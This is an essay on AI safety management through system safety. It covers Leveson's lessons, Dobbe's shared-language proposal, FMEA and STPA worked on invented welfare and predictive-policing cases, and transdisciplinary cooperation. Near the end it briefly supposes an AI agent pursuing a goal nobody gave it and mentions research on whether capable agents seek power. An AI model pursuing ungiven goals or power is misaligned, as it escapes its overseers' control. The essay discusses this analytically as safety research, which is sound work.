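# Transdisciplinary safety management for AI: a shared language for hazards among engineers, social scientists and affected communities

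## What hazard, harm and risk mean, and who would have to agree on them

Safety management means finding out what can go wrong with a system, deciding who has to prevent it and checking that they do. For AI systems, this work involves engineers, who build and test the software, and social scientists, who study the institutions that use it. It also concerns the people the software affects. These groups tend to describe the same event in different words. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology concluded that managing AI safety well takes transdisciplinary work, which includes people from outside research, and "a shared language that allows involvement of all levels of society". He drew on system safety, the engineering field that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and institutions, and took his seven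 lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson. The phrase about all levels of society echoes Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher who in 1997 urged analysts to map, for each category of hazard, who controls what from the top of society to the bottom.

### One refusal, three accounts

In an invented example, a city buys software to advise its caseworkers on welfare claims. Every month the program compares the income each claimant declared with the wages her employer reported, and marks the claim as irregular if the two differ by more than a fifth. One claimant works in a warehouse that pays her every four weeks, so she has thirteen paydays a year, and this year two of them fall in October. The program marks her claim, although her income over the year is exactly what she declared and she is entitled to the money. Her caseworker has forty files to close that day and an instruction to refuse marked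 claims unless the file contains an explanation. Her file doesn't contain one, so the caseworker refuses the claim. She receives a letter with a reason code and a telephone number, and when she calls the number she reaches a recording.

An engineer would call this a wrong output, because the program flagged an honest claim, and would say the comparison needs an exception for four-weekly wages. A sociologist would say that the office treated a family as suspects, that the comparison falls hardest on people with uneven wages, and that the instruction leaves them to prove their honesty to an office that doesn't answer the phone. The claimant would say that the rent is unpaid and there is nobody to ask.

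None of the three accounts is wrong, but each makes someone different responsible for the repair. In the engineer's account it is the software company, in the sociologist's it is whoever wrote the instruction, and in the claimant's it is whoever decides how many people answer the telephone. If the city hears only from the engineer, it will get an exception for four-weekly wages, but a claimant who receives six months of back pay at once will still get the same letter.

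### Loss, hazard, harm, risk and failure

A loss is an outcome that people have agreed they must prevent, such as a death or, in the city's case, the wrongful refusal of benefits.

In system safety, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, preferred this to the broader definition of anything with the potential to do harm, because nearly every state of a working system has that potential. Any aeroplane in the air could crash, for example, and a designer can do little to remove that possibility short of keeping it on the ground. But air traffic control should never let two aeroplanes come closer than the minimum separation, and engineers can design against that.

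The welfare office needs an equivalent of minimum separation. Its hazard could be defined as an honest claim being marked irregular while nobody with the authority to clear it knows of the mistake. The power to refuse claims can't be the hazard, because refusing claims is part of the office's job. On a quiet day, a caseworker who remembers about four-weekly wages clears the mark and no harm results, but when there are forty files on the desk, the refusal goes out.

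Harm is the damage that people, groups or the environment actually suffer, such as arrears, an eviction notice or weeks of worry. Leveson's appendix of definitions covers hazard, accident and loss but has no entry for harm. That omission is reasonable for someone designing a spacecraft, but the claimant would start with the harm and might never consider the hazard.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Leveson divides it further into how likely the hazard is, how bad the worst result could be, how likely the hazard is to lead to a loss, and how long people are exposed to it. These distinctions matter in the welfare case. If the city has 50,000 claimants and 1,000 of them get their wages every four weeks, all of those 1,000 have a month with two paydays every year, so the program wrongly marks about 2 per cent of claimants annually for this reason. An engineer might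 find that tolerable. But the warehouse worker is almost certain to be wrongly marked every year, in a predictable month, while a claimant with a monthly salary has no chance of being marked for this reason. Exposure matters too, because a claimant whose mark is cleared the next morning only has to make a telephone call, but one whose mark stands for six weeks could lose their home.

A failure is a part's inability to do what its designers intended. Nothing in the city's case was a failure in this sense, although that is the word most people would use first.

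### When every part works

The employer reported the wages correctly, the program compared two figures correctly, and the caseworker followed her instruction. Leveson calls the result of such a combination a component interaction accident, and her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs gave off spurious signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal. The software treated signals from the legs as proof of a landing, as its requirements specified. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), it shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

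Leveson and Thomas also describe a more everyday case from the coast of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked perfectly when ferries carried them, so the cars would not start on the other side, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

The same thing happens in organisations. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 passengers and crew died. In Leveson's account, which follows Rasmussen's analysis, the people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made sensible decisions given the information they had, but did not know how their decisions affected one another's.

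Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The welfare office illustrates why it isn't necessary, which is the less obvious half of the claim. A caseworker who ignores the instruction and rings the claimant is unreliable in engineering terms, because she departs from the procedure, but she prevents the loss. Leveson observes that organisations praise such people when the deviation turns out well and punish them when it doesn't.

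The choice of method therefore matters as well as the choice of words. An analyst using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail, could check every line of the city's program and find nothing wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts instead from how people and machines control the system.

Even an analyst who starts by looking for hazards has to decide where the system ends. Leveson acknowledges that this choice is arbitrary and advises drawing the boundary around the conditions over which the designer has some control. The designers of a chemical plant can prevent a release of toxic gas. They can't choose the wind or stop people from building houses near the fence, though a local government can do something about the houses. If the software company draws its boundary around the program,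 the forty files and the recorded message fall outside it, like the wind, and the company isn't responsible for them. If it draws the boundary around the benefits office, they become part of the hazard. Much of the disagreement between the engineer and the sociologist is about where to draw this boundary. Dobbe, writing about software that predicts crime, sides with the sociologist and argues that the boundary should include the police practices that produced the data and the setting in which officers use the predictions.

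### Who draws up the list

A loss is defined partly by agreement, so it matters who agrees. Leveson makes agreement on the losses the first step of any safety effort. She writes that the customer generally defines them, and that the government occasionally does in a regulated industry. She also lists user groups, insurers, professional societies and other stakeholders as possible sources. Hazards depend on agreement too, since no set is right or wrong and stakeholders settle on the ones they think it is important to avoid. In most systems, that leaves the choice to the developer and the customer.

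The city is the customer here. It might well put payments to people who aren't entitled to them at the top of its list of losses and leave out wrongful refusals. The October refusal would then not count as a loss, and the city could truthfully report that its system was safe.

The method doesn't require this result. Leveson reprints a list of losses for a mission to an icy moon, and one entry is the death or mutation of the moon's organisms, "if they exist". The same method could cover a warehouse worker's rent, but someone has to put it on the list, and the mission's planners included people who cared about microbes. The Eclipse Foundation, a software organisation, quotes a definition from the *STPA Handbook* in which a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders". This covers the rent if the claimant counts as a stakeholder.

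Dobbe describes a real case in which the list of harms was too short. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials had used a risk classification system in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongfully accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that the designers should have included in their model how a wrong classification would affect a family's finances and health, and that they could then have written constraints to rule out the unjustified accusations. He makes this argument in hindsight and reports no test of it, but he does place the omission at the stage where people decide what counts as harm.

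Rating harms by severity doesn't solve the problem. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, an earlier call for transdisciplinary work on AI safety, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) proposed scoring recorded incidents by the intensity of the harm. They conceded that such scores depend on who perceives the harm and may not generalise, so they suggested concentrating on harms above an agreed threshold, such as lethal cases, where people disagree less. That would make agreement easier, but it would exclude harms below the threshold, such as the unpaid rent.

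### Several disciplines, and people from none

"Transdisciplinary" is easily confused with "multidisciplinary" and "interdisciplinary". In Wayne State University's *Definitions*, multidisciplinary researchers work independently, each within their own discipline, and combine their efforts at the end. The university's example is a review of nicotine research to which a pharmacologist, a psychologist and a neuroscientist each contribute sections. For the city, that would mean one report with an engineer's chapter on error rates and a sociologist's chapter on suspicion. Interdisciplinary work integrates the knowledge, so the engineer and the sociologist would work out together, say, which patterns of pay produce wrong marks and why the office reads them as dishonesty. Transdisciplinary work also integrates knowledge, but it adds "values, knowledge, know-how and expertise from non-academic sources",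 according to Julie Thompson Klein's 2010 definition, which appears in Utrecht University's *What is transdisciplinary research?*. The OECD's *Addressing Societal Challenges Using Transdisciplinary Research* (2020) likewise includes "(non-academic) stakeholder communities".

The reasons for involving outsiders are partly practical. Lang, Wiek and colleagues, in their much-cited 2012 article *Transdisciplinary research in sustainability science*, give three: to integrate the best available knowledge, to reconcile values and preferences, and to create ownership of problems and solutions. The warehouse worker knows about the thirteenth payday, which nobody at the software company thought of. She may also have views on whether a wrongful refusal is worse than an overpayment, a question that testing cannot settle.

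Still, calling a project transdisciplinary does not guarantee that the people it affects take part. Brandt et al. (2013) define transdisciplinary research by the active input of "practitioners from outside academia", so a project that consulted the city's managers and caseworkers but no claimants would meet the definition. The first of the main challenges they list is that scientists from different traditions lack a shared framing of the problem. Researchers have trouble even defining the field itself. Bammer (2024), in *Why is it so hard to agree on definitions of interdisciplinarity*, uses Klein's history of the competing classifications to explain why the demand for clear definitions keeps going unmet.

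Affected people are those a system acts on, whether or not they use it. The claimant and her children never touch the program, but they all live with its mark. An affected community is a group of affected people in a common situation, such as the city's four-weekly workers, who may not know they share one until somebody compares their letters. An indirect stakeholder acts for affected people without building or running the system, such as an ombudsman, a tenants' union or a welfare charity. The caseworker belongs to none of these groups because she helps to run the system, though she may well be blamed for it.

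It is easy to overlook the difference between the claimant and the ombudsman. Dobbe writes of "affected stakeholders" without defining them, and argues that vulnerable people and communities should have a say. In his summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (December 2022), he lists the actors who keep complex systems safe, from users and developers to auditors, regulators and civil society. The list omits claimants, unless civil society is meant to speak for them. An ombudsman may do that well, but he knows only about the people who complained. He will also probably describe the refusal as an unlawful decision, which adds a fourth account of what happened that October.

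These people may need one vocabulary, or only enough in common to act together. Dobbe's proposal is attractive because, if they all meant the same thing by "hazard", they could put the unanswered telephone and the faulty comparison on the same list, with the name of the person who has to fix each. But they might instead agree on a single rule, that no payment stops until somebody has spoken to the claimant, and still disagree about whether the refusal was an error or an insult. A common vocabulary could also disadvantage the people it is meant to help. Dobbe warns that system safety depends on formal models, and that its methods "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". Engineers wrote most of the existing terms, so claimants would probably have to do most of the learning.

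## The argument from system safety for a shared language

Claimants who have to learn a vocabulary that engineers wrote deserve a reason. Dobbe uses the phrase "shared language" in the abstract of his 2022 chapter but doesn't define it, so the reason has to come from the seven lessons he takes from Leveson. Most of them are about how accidents happen, but some are about words or about who tells what to whom.

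| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI systems |
|---|---|
| 1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the people and institutions around the software. |
| 2. Accidents involve the whole system, and a chain of events can't describe them. | Set constraints on how the parts behave together, and check that somebody can enforce them. |
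| 3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk. | Write down the conditions for safe control in a process model. |
| 4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment. | Align the mental models of designers, operators and affected people. |
| 5. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe. | Include the software, and the companies and cloud services it depends on, in the hazard analysis. |
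| 6. Systems drift towards higher risk, and the drift is predictable. | Use audits, investigations and reporting systems to catch it. |
| 7. Blame is the enemy of safety. | Build a culture in which people can report trouble without fear. |

The clearest argument about language comes from lesson 5. Leveson traced nearly all the serious accidents involving software over two decades to flawed requirements, meaning that programmers wrote correct code for the wrong instructions. Dobbe blames outsourcing, which adds extra conversations between the people who know the setting, including users and affected stakeholders, and the people who write the code. At the welfare office, the woman who knew about four-weekly wages had no part in those conversations. This is a good argument for getting that fact from the warehouse to the software company, but a weaker one for a common vocabulary, since she could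 have explained her paydays in her own words.

Lesson 3 is explicitly about communication. The claimant can't act on the fact that the program wrongly marks 2 per cent of claimants a year. A constraint, a rule about what must never happen, is more useful to her. If the rule is that no payment stops until somebody has spoken to the claimant, then she, the caseworker and the ombudsman all know whether the city kept it. Dobbe himself prefers constraints for a more technical reason. Engineers train most AI models to make bad outputs rare, but that guarantees nothing about the ones that remain, so he wants people to name the dangerous situations and put a safeguard against each.

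Constraints also change who has to act after an accident. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a lorry that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said in its first news release that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. That account leaves little to do except watch the road more carefully. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged the human errors but also found that Tesla's design let the driver disengage for long periods and use the feature in ways the company's own guidance warned against. Dobbe turns this finding into constraints on the design, which must prevent prolonged disengagement and must not rely on the vision system where its mistakes can lead to a hazard. The Board didn't need drivers or bereaved families to share its vocabulary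 to reach its finding, because it had the power to investigate.

### Goal, action, observability and model

To work out which constraints a system needs, Dobbe uses four conditions to describe whoever or whatever controls it. An air traffic controller normally meets all four. She has a goal, to land the aeroplanes, which includes the safety constraint that no two may come closer than the minimum separation. She can act on the situation, because pilots follow her instructions. She can observe it, because radar shows her where the aeroplanes are. And she has a model of it, an idea of where each aeroplane will be in a minute. Dobbe adds that people who work with AI also need a model of how the AI behaves.

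According to Leveson, accidents often happen when a controller's model doesn't match what it is meant to represent. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as such a mismatch, in which a false signal from the legs made the computer's model show the craft as already on the ground.

Even within system safety, the vocabulary is not fully settled. Thomas uses "process model" to mean only the controller's beliefs, while Dobbe uses it for all four conditions together and, a few lines later, quotes Leveson using it in Thomas's sense.

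The four conditions translate well into ordinary questions: what are you supposed to prevent, what can you do about it, how would you find out if it was happening, and how do you think it works? The caseworker at the welfare office knows she can refuse the claim or pay it. But she has no way of finding out about a mistake, since nobody picks up the telephone, and nobody told her that four-weekly wages distort the comparison. Someone with no engineering training can ask these questions and follow the answers. Dobbe asked much the same questions about the Dutch childcare benefits system, and they are the best evidence in his chapter that a shared language is possible. Unlike the other questions, what to prevent can't be decided by inspecting the system, and the four conditions don't settle who gets to decide it.

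### Whose picture of the system

A mental model is a person's beliefs about what a system does and how it will respond. Designers and operators tend to form different ones. Operators depart from the procedures that designers write, often for sound reasons, such as being short of time or knowing something first-hand that the designers didn't. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that in practice nobody follows instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by following them strictly.

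Leveson and Thomas relay an example from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz. The rudder pedals in the university's flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aeroplane dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots pressed the brakes longer and harder than they needed to. A manager could have punished the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best solution was to fix the software.

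In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Most of the press coverage was about the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's role as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of its drivers and its lack of adequate measures against the complacency that automation encourages. Dobbe, drawing on Leveson, proposes designing for operators who will make mistakes. He argues that they should have more than one way to keep the system safe, be able to act in small steps, and see their errors while they can still reverse them.

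Leveson's diagram of mental models covers designers and operators. Dobbe adds other stakeholders, who form their own ideas of how a system behaves and how far they can depend on it. He doesn't say whose idea should change when they differ. Suppose a resident thinks the police use a crime forecast as an excuse to search her sons, while the designer thinks officers use it to decide where to park. Explaining the software to the resident might align their ideas, as might sending the designer out with a patrol, but only the second would change anything for her sons.

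Dobbe does suggest some channels, including audits that reach affected stakeholders and systems for reporting problems. He also lists the usual reasons people don't report: the form is confusing, nothing happens afterwards, or they fear somebody will use the information against them. Residents with complaints about the police have more reason than most to fear this.

### All levels of society

Rasmussen meant something narrower by "all levels of society" than Dobbe does. His levels run from government at the top, through regulators and associations, to the company, its managers, its staff and the hazardous process itself. Each level has its own academic specialists, with lawyers and political scientists studying the top, psychologists the staff and engineers the machinery. Rasmussen himself had worked in most of these disciplines, starting with control systems for industrial plants and ending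 with experts in legislation.

He complained that each discipline studies a single level across different kinds of organisation. Management researchers, for example, compare managers in hospitals, factories and banks, and pay little attention to what these organisations do. He wanted vertical studies that follow one type of hazard from the law down to the machinery, asking at each level who makes the decisions, what they are trying to achieve, what they can see and what they can change. These questions are close to Dobbe's four conditions.

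Rasmussen drew up such a map for shipping, based on accidents to supertankers and ferries, and marked twelve conflicts on it. About half are failures to pass on information. For example, the classification societies, which inspect and certify ships, communicated poorly with designers, and captains received inadequate guidance. It isn't obvious that a shared vocabulary would have helped. Shipowners and classification societies presumably understood each other very well, and they co-operated while keeping legislators badly informed.

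Rasmussen comes close to asking for a shared language in one place. A workplace has many kinds of hazard, which need different strategies, so he thought decision makers at every level had to agree on what those hazards are like before they could decide how to communicate about them. He and Inge Svedung returned to the subject in *Proactive risk management in a dynamic society* (2000), calling the flow of information among decision makers at all levels of society a key problem.

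Rasmussen has decision makers in mind throughout. His scheme places unions and interest organisations beside the regulators, but when he discusses regulation, "persons at risk (e.g., workers, community)" appear as people to whom a company must disclose its documents. Dobbe quotes the phrase about all levels of society in support of audits that include affected stakeholders, but Rasmussen's paper doesn't go that far. The claim that affected people should help to decide is Dobbe's own and needs a separate defence.

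### Scoring the parts with FMEA

Dobbe's main example of a hazard outside the software is predictive policing, which he had discussed in an earlier paper with Deborah Raji. Engineers have proposed metrics and tools to remove bias from a crime-predicting model's outputs. But if a police force already patrols some neighbourhoods too heavily, its officers will go on making more arrests there, and the force may then retrain the model on those arrests. Dobbe wants all this inside the system boundary, but he takes the example no further. The illustrative analysis that follows uses an invented city and invented scores. The city's police department has bought software that ranks districts every week by expected crime, and a commander uses the ranking to assign patrols.

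A Failure Mode and Effects Analysis starts with a team, often of five to seven people, which may include suppliers. The team divides the software into parts and records what each part should do. One part assigns each crime report to a district, another loads the week's reports, and another calculates the forecast. For every part, the team lists the ways it could fail, the effect and causes of each failure, and any existing check that might catch it. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores. If the software sometimes puts burglaries in the wrong district, the team might score this 8 for severity, because patrols will go to the wrong place, 5 for occurrence, and 6 for detection, because the only check is a clerk who reads a sample of the reports. The product is 8 × 5 × 6 = 240.

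| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software assigns reports to the wrong district | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| The forecast grows less accurate as crime patterns change | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| The week's reports load a day late | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |

A high detection score means that a failure is hard to detect, which is the opposite of what most people would guess. On the scale in *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a standard scoring sheet, 10 means that the existing check cannot detect the failure or that there is no check, and 1 means that the check is almost certain to detect it. The scale runs this way because the team multiplies the detection score by two other scores for which high means bad. If somebody reversed the scale by mistake, the late reports would score 5 × 6 × 9 = 270 and the wrong districts 8 × 5 × 5 =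 200, so the team would start with the late reports, which everybody notices the next morning anyway.

Once the scale is corrected, the team starts with the problem of wrong districts. It adds an automatic address check, which lowers the detection score to 2 and the product to 80, so the drifting forecast is now at the top of the list.

FMEA is itself a kind of shared language. An engineer and a supplier who have both used it can compare a score of 240 with one of 120 without much explanation. According to *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, team members whose ratings differ by one category should average them, and those further apart must talk until everyone can accept the result, without a majority vote. The scores are less reliable than they look, though. A failure that kills someone (10), happens rarely (2) and is fairly hard to detect (6) scores 120, the same as the drifting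 forecast. Quality Magazine's *Demystifying Design FMEAs* calls severity ratings subjective and warns that a manufacturer who sets priorities mainly by the product of the three ratings may be wrong up to half the time. Only team members give scores, and in this city the team includes nobody from the districts that the software ranks.

A different problem appears when nothing fails. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of drug possession, which police discover mostly by stopping people. The department has always sent six patrols to North and four to South. Each patrol finds ten offences a week, so the records show 60 in North and 40 in South. Forecasting software trained on these records predicts 60 and 40, so the commander sends six patrols to North and four to South again, and the next week's records show the same numbers. The forecast matches the records exactly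 every week, although it only reproduces the way the department has always distributed its patrols.

An FMEA of the model alone would give this no score. A careful team might list "unrepresentative training data" as a data failure, and an FMEA of the whole police operation would be more likely to catch the problem. But people using the method look for what each part has failed to do, and in North and South every part has worked as intended.

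### Predictive policing in four STPA steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis has four steps. Analysts define what they want to prevent, map who controls what, look for decisions that could lead to a hazard, and work out why somebody might make them.

Step one starts with losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each answer into a loss. In the invented city the losses could include these:

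- L-1: Police stop, search or arrest someone without good grounds.
- L-2: An encounter with the police injures or kills someone.
- L-3: A victim of crime gets no help in time.

The hazards are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses:

- H-1: Police concentrate patrols in a district out of proportion to the crime there (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: Officers treat people as suspects because of the district they are in (L-1, L-2).
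- H-3: A district with serious crime has no patrol within reach (L-3).

"The model is biased" doesn't belong on this list because a biased model is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn beginners against confusing the two, and give brake failure as an example of a possible cause. They also tell analysts to leave out the word "unsafe", because it makes the wording circular, and to stop at about seven to ten hazards.

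Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. H-1 becomes the rule that police must not concentrate patrols in a district out of proportion to the crime there. Enforcing that rule requires a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where the patrols went. The department doesn't have one, and the first step of the analysis has already shown that it needs one.

Step two is the control structure, a map of who directs whom and what feedback they receive. VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, describes it as a hierarchy in which those with more authority are nearer the top and commands are downward arrows. In the city, the council sets the police budget, the chief sets targets for the commander, the commander assigns patrols, and officers stop people on the street. The software company sends the commander a ranking. Officers' records go up to the commander and across to the software company,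 which retrains the model on them. Complaints from residents go to an office that reports to the chief once a year, and no arrow leads from the residents to the commander or the company.

In step three, analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. There are four ways, and the commander's patrol orders could go wrong in all of them.

| What goes wrong | The commander's patrol orders | Hazard |
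|---|---|---|
| She gives an order that leads to a hazard | She sends extra patrols to North because it ranks high, when the ranking reflects earlier patrols | H-1 |
| She doesn't give an order when safety needs one | She sends nobody to a low-ranked district where residents are reporting assaults | H-3 |
| She gives the order too early or too late | She moves patrols to a district a week after a run of burglaries there has ended | H-1, H-3 |
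| She keeps it up too long or stops too soon | She leaves extra patrols in North for months after calls from the public have fallen | H-1 |

In step four, the analysts explain how each of these could come about. The commander may believe that the records measure crime, because records are the only feedback she gets. Or she may give a sensible order that is not carried out as she intended. For example, she may send officers to North to talk to shopkeepers about burglary, but they stop people instead because the chief's targets count stops. This step is difficult. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck here and proposes a more formal structure to help them. Residents who want to join in may also find it difficult.

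The resulting repairs would fall to several people. The company could stop training the model on offences that only patrols discover. The department could show the commander how many stops in each district found nothing. The chief could drop the target for stops, and the council could give somebody outside the police the power to suspend the software. An FMEA of the model alone would probably have missed the loop between North's records and North's patrols, and the officers' response to a target. It would probably also have missed the commander's decision to send nobody to the assaults, since the low ranking behind it is a valid output. According to slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), some scenarios are unreliable but not unsafe, and engineers need STPA for those that are unsafe but not unreliable.

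STPA would also have picked up the burglaries in the wrong district, as one more reason for a bad patrol order, but it wouldn't have given them a score of 240. Analysts can rank their findings by the losses they lead to, but that ranking doesn't show how often each one occurs, which a department that can afford only one repair would want to know. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found more than the older methods in every comparison, but they are its advocates. Researchers have since tried it on AI systems.

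### The quarrel with the International AI Safety Report

In January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can put to many different uses. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which appeared within about a week, mainly criticises the report for treating safety as a matter of how reliably a model behaves. For instance, the report concluded that no current method can reliably prevent a model from producing even overtly unsafe outputs, which Dobbe describes as a finding about reliability. Weather models often make wrong predictions, but aviation copes because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes, while a highly accurate facial recognition system can do great harm in the hands of somebody who wants to persecute a minority.

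Some of Dobbe's objections are about the report's glossary. It defines a "system" as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. That leaves out the user, the organisation and its rules. It defines the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs, although Dobbe notes that its examples, such as misuse and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, already go beyond outputs. By these definitions, the police software in the invented city consists of the model and the commander's screen, and the chief's target for stops falls outside the system.

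Dobbe also asks who chose the risks. The report groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and he finds no account of how the risks were selected. It warns that malfunctions can pose serious risks even when users intend no harm. Dobbe objects to this focus on users' intentions. Developers can foresee a type of malfunction once they know about it, so he holds those who develop or deploy the system responsible for preventing it.

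Dobbe quotes the report's definition of system safety as an approach that combines engineering and management principles to identify and control hazards throughout a system's life. For general-purpose AI, the report says, this includes understanding how hardware and software interact with "organisational structures, and human factors". Dobbe calls this encouraging but complains that it never reached the executive summary. The report defines "system" narrowly in its glossary but uses it broadly when discussing system safety, which is some evidence for his view that the field lacks a common language. It also suggests that agreeing on the right words is not enough, since the report has them and still concentrates on technical measures.

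Dobbe's reply is a quick policy brief that he admits is not comprehensive. He finds the same split between technical and social experts in the working groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He then says there are many successful examples of designing the technical and social sides together, but names none at that point. He later draws comparisons with fields such as aviation, road traffic and medical devices, which had decades to develop their safety practices.

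### A field wider than engineering

Philosophers have questioned whether system safety should define the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue against defining it as a branch of safety engineering because that would exclude theoretical work on whether very capable AI agents would tend to seek resources and power, philosophical work on what it means to align AI with human interests, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. They say it would also lead governments to consult only engineers. They add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI agents.

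This objection applies only partly to Dobbe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite him in a footnote among authors who connect the two fields, and say that some of these authors merely want to apply lessons from safety engineering to AI. They object to the stronger claim that engineering methods define AI safety, which they find in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. Dobbe makes the weaker claim. System safety as he and Leveson understand it also covers law, politics, psychology and public sentiment, so it would leave out much less than Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear.

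A shared language based on STPA would still leave some things out. An analyst could put an AI agent into a control structure and write a scenario in which the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. To judge how seriously to take that scenario, she would need the theoretical work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to protect. Some objections also can't be written as losses. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and they place them outside AI safety. A resident of North might accept that the forecast has never hurt her and still think that the police have no business ranking her street. The first step of STPA is to identify losses, and her objection doesn't name one.

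### Models with no fixed use

Hazard analysis starts from a system in a setting. The invented city is easy to analyse because everyone knows what the software is for. But a company that trains a general-purpose model may sell it to hospitals, schools and police departments, and to people who never say what they want it for. It is hard to see where the company's analysts would draw the system's boundary.

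Dobbe accepts the difficulty and takes it as evidence against the models. One of his headings calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". He draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do or should never do. He regards large generative models as the extreme case, since their own developers can't explain how they work. He argues that nobody can make any claim about a system's safety without specifying the setting in which it will be used. For many safety-critical uses, the logical choice may be to build something simpler or not to use AI.

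That is good advice for a police department, which can refuse to buy. It is less helpful to a regulator dealing with a model that the public already uses, or with malicious users, who will choose a setting that no analyst picked. Still, the developer decides when to release a model, whom to give access to and when to withdraw it, and it gets some feedback, such as reports of misuse. An analyst could apply STPA to those decisions in the same way as to the commander's patrol orders. Dobbe doesn't attempt this in his brief, and the analysis would be much vaguer than one for a single city.

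### Who draws the diagram

Dobbe concedes that his methods impose power relationships, but he doesn't think these are necessarily bad, as long as people make them explicit and use the methods to empower those who need protection. He compares this with healthcare, where he says patient safety has become the central focus in successful systems.

For a procedure he turns to Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot who studies how organisations respond to accidents. Dekker thinks it matters less "whose version gets to rule the roost" than whether the organisation is open about which version it chooses and how. He recommends deciding how to handle an incident, who takes part, and who decides who takes part. The residents of North would need to ask about the last of these. But Dekker was writing about staff, who have colleagues and perhaps a union, and whose employer needs them to keep reporting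 problems. The police department can carry on without the residents' reports, and may even prefer to.

The control structure diagram puts the people with the most power of command at the top, so the residents are at the bottom. Whatever they say counts as feedback, which the people above them can use or ignore. An accurate diagram would at least make that visible, and anyone looking at it could point out that no arrow leads from the residents to the commander. Adding the arrow is easy, but making the commander answer to the residents would take a decision by the chief or the council, who may have seen the diagram and be content with the arrangement.

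## The argument that groups can cooperate without a single language

Residents could use the channel missing from the police department's diagram to complain in their own words, provided the commander understood enough to move a patrol. Some sociologists and historians of science think much cooperation works this way, between people who never agree on what they are working on together. If they are right, a city may need less than Dobbe's shared language.

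The main cases for this argument come from a museum and from physics, so it helps to try the argument on a hazard log. This is a running list of hazards that notes who has to deal with each one and what they have done so far. Suppose the invented city starts a log for its patrol software and lets the company's engineers, a few university sociologists and the residents of North all write in it.

### Trappers, collectors and a map of California

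In 1908 Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. She wanted a record of the state's animals before farms and towns displaced them. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, needed many specimens, with exact notes on where each animal had lived, to develop his theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection. The university cared about money and prestige, and the trappers about money. Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

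Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, use the first three decades of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology as evidence that people can cooperate without consensus. They explain this partly through boundary objects, which several groups use and which are loose enough for each group to adapt to its own purposes but stable enough for all to recognise as the same thing. They describe four types, and a hazard log could contain all of them.

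| Type of boundary object | At the museum | In the city's hazard log |
|---|---|---|
| Repository, an indexed store from which each group takes what it needs | The collection of specimens | The log itself, which engineers search for data faults and residents search for their own street |
| Ideal type, a description too vague to fit any single case exactly | The idea of a species | "Too many patrols", which everyone can use before anybody has measured it |
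| Coincident boundaries, the same outline with different contents | Maps of California, which collectors filled with campsites and trails and biologists with ecological zones | North, which is a patrol area to the commander and a neighbourhood to the people who live there |
| Standardised form | The form that collectors completed for each animal | The form for a new entry |

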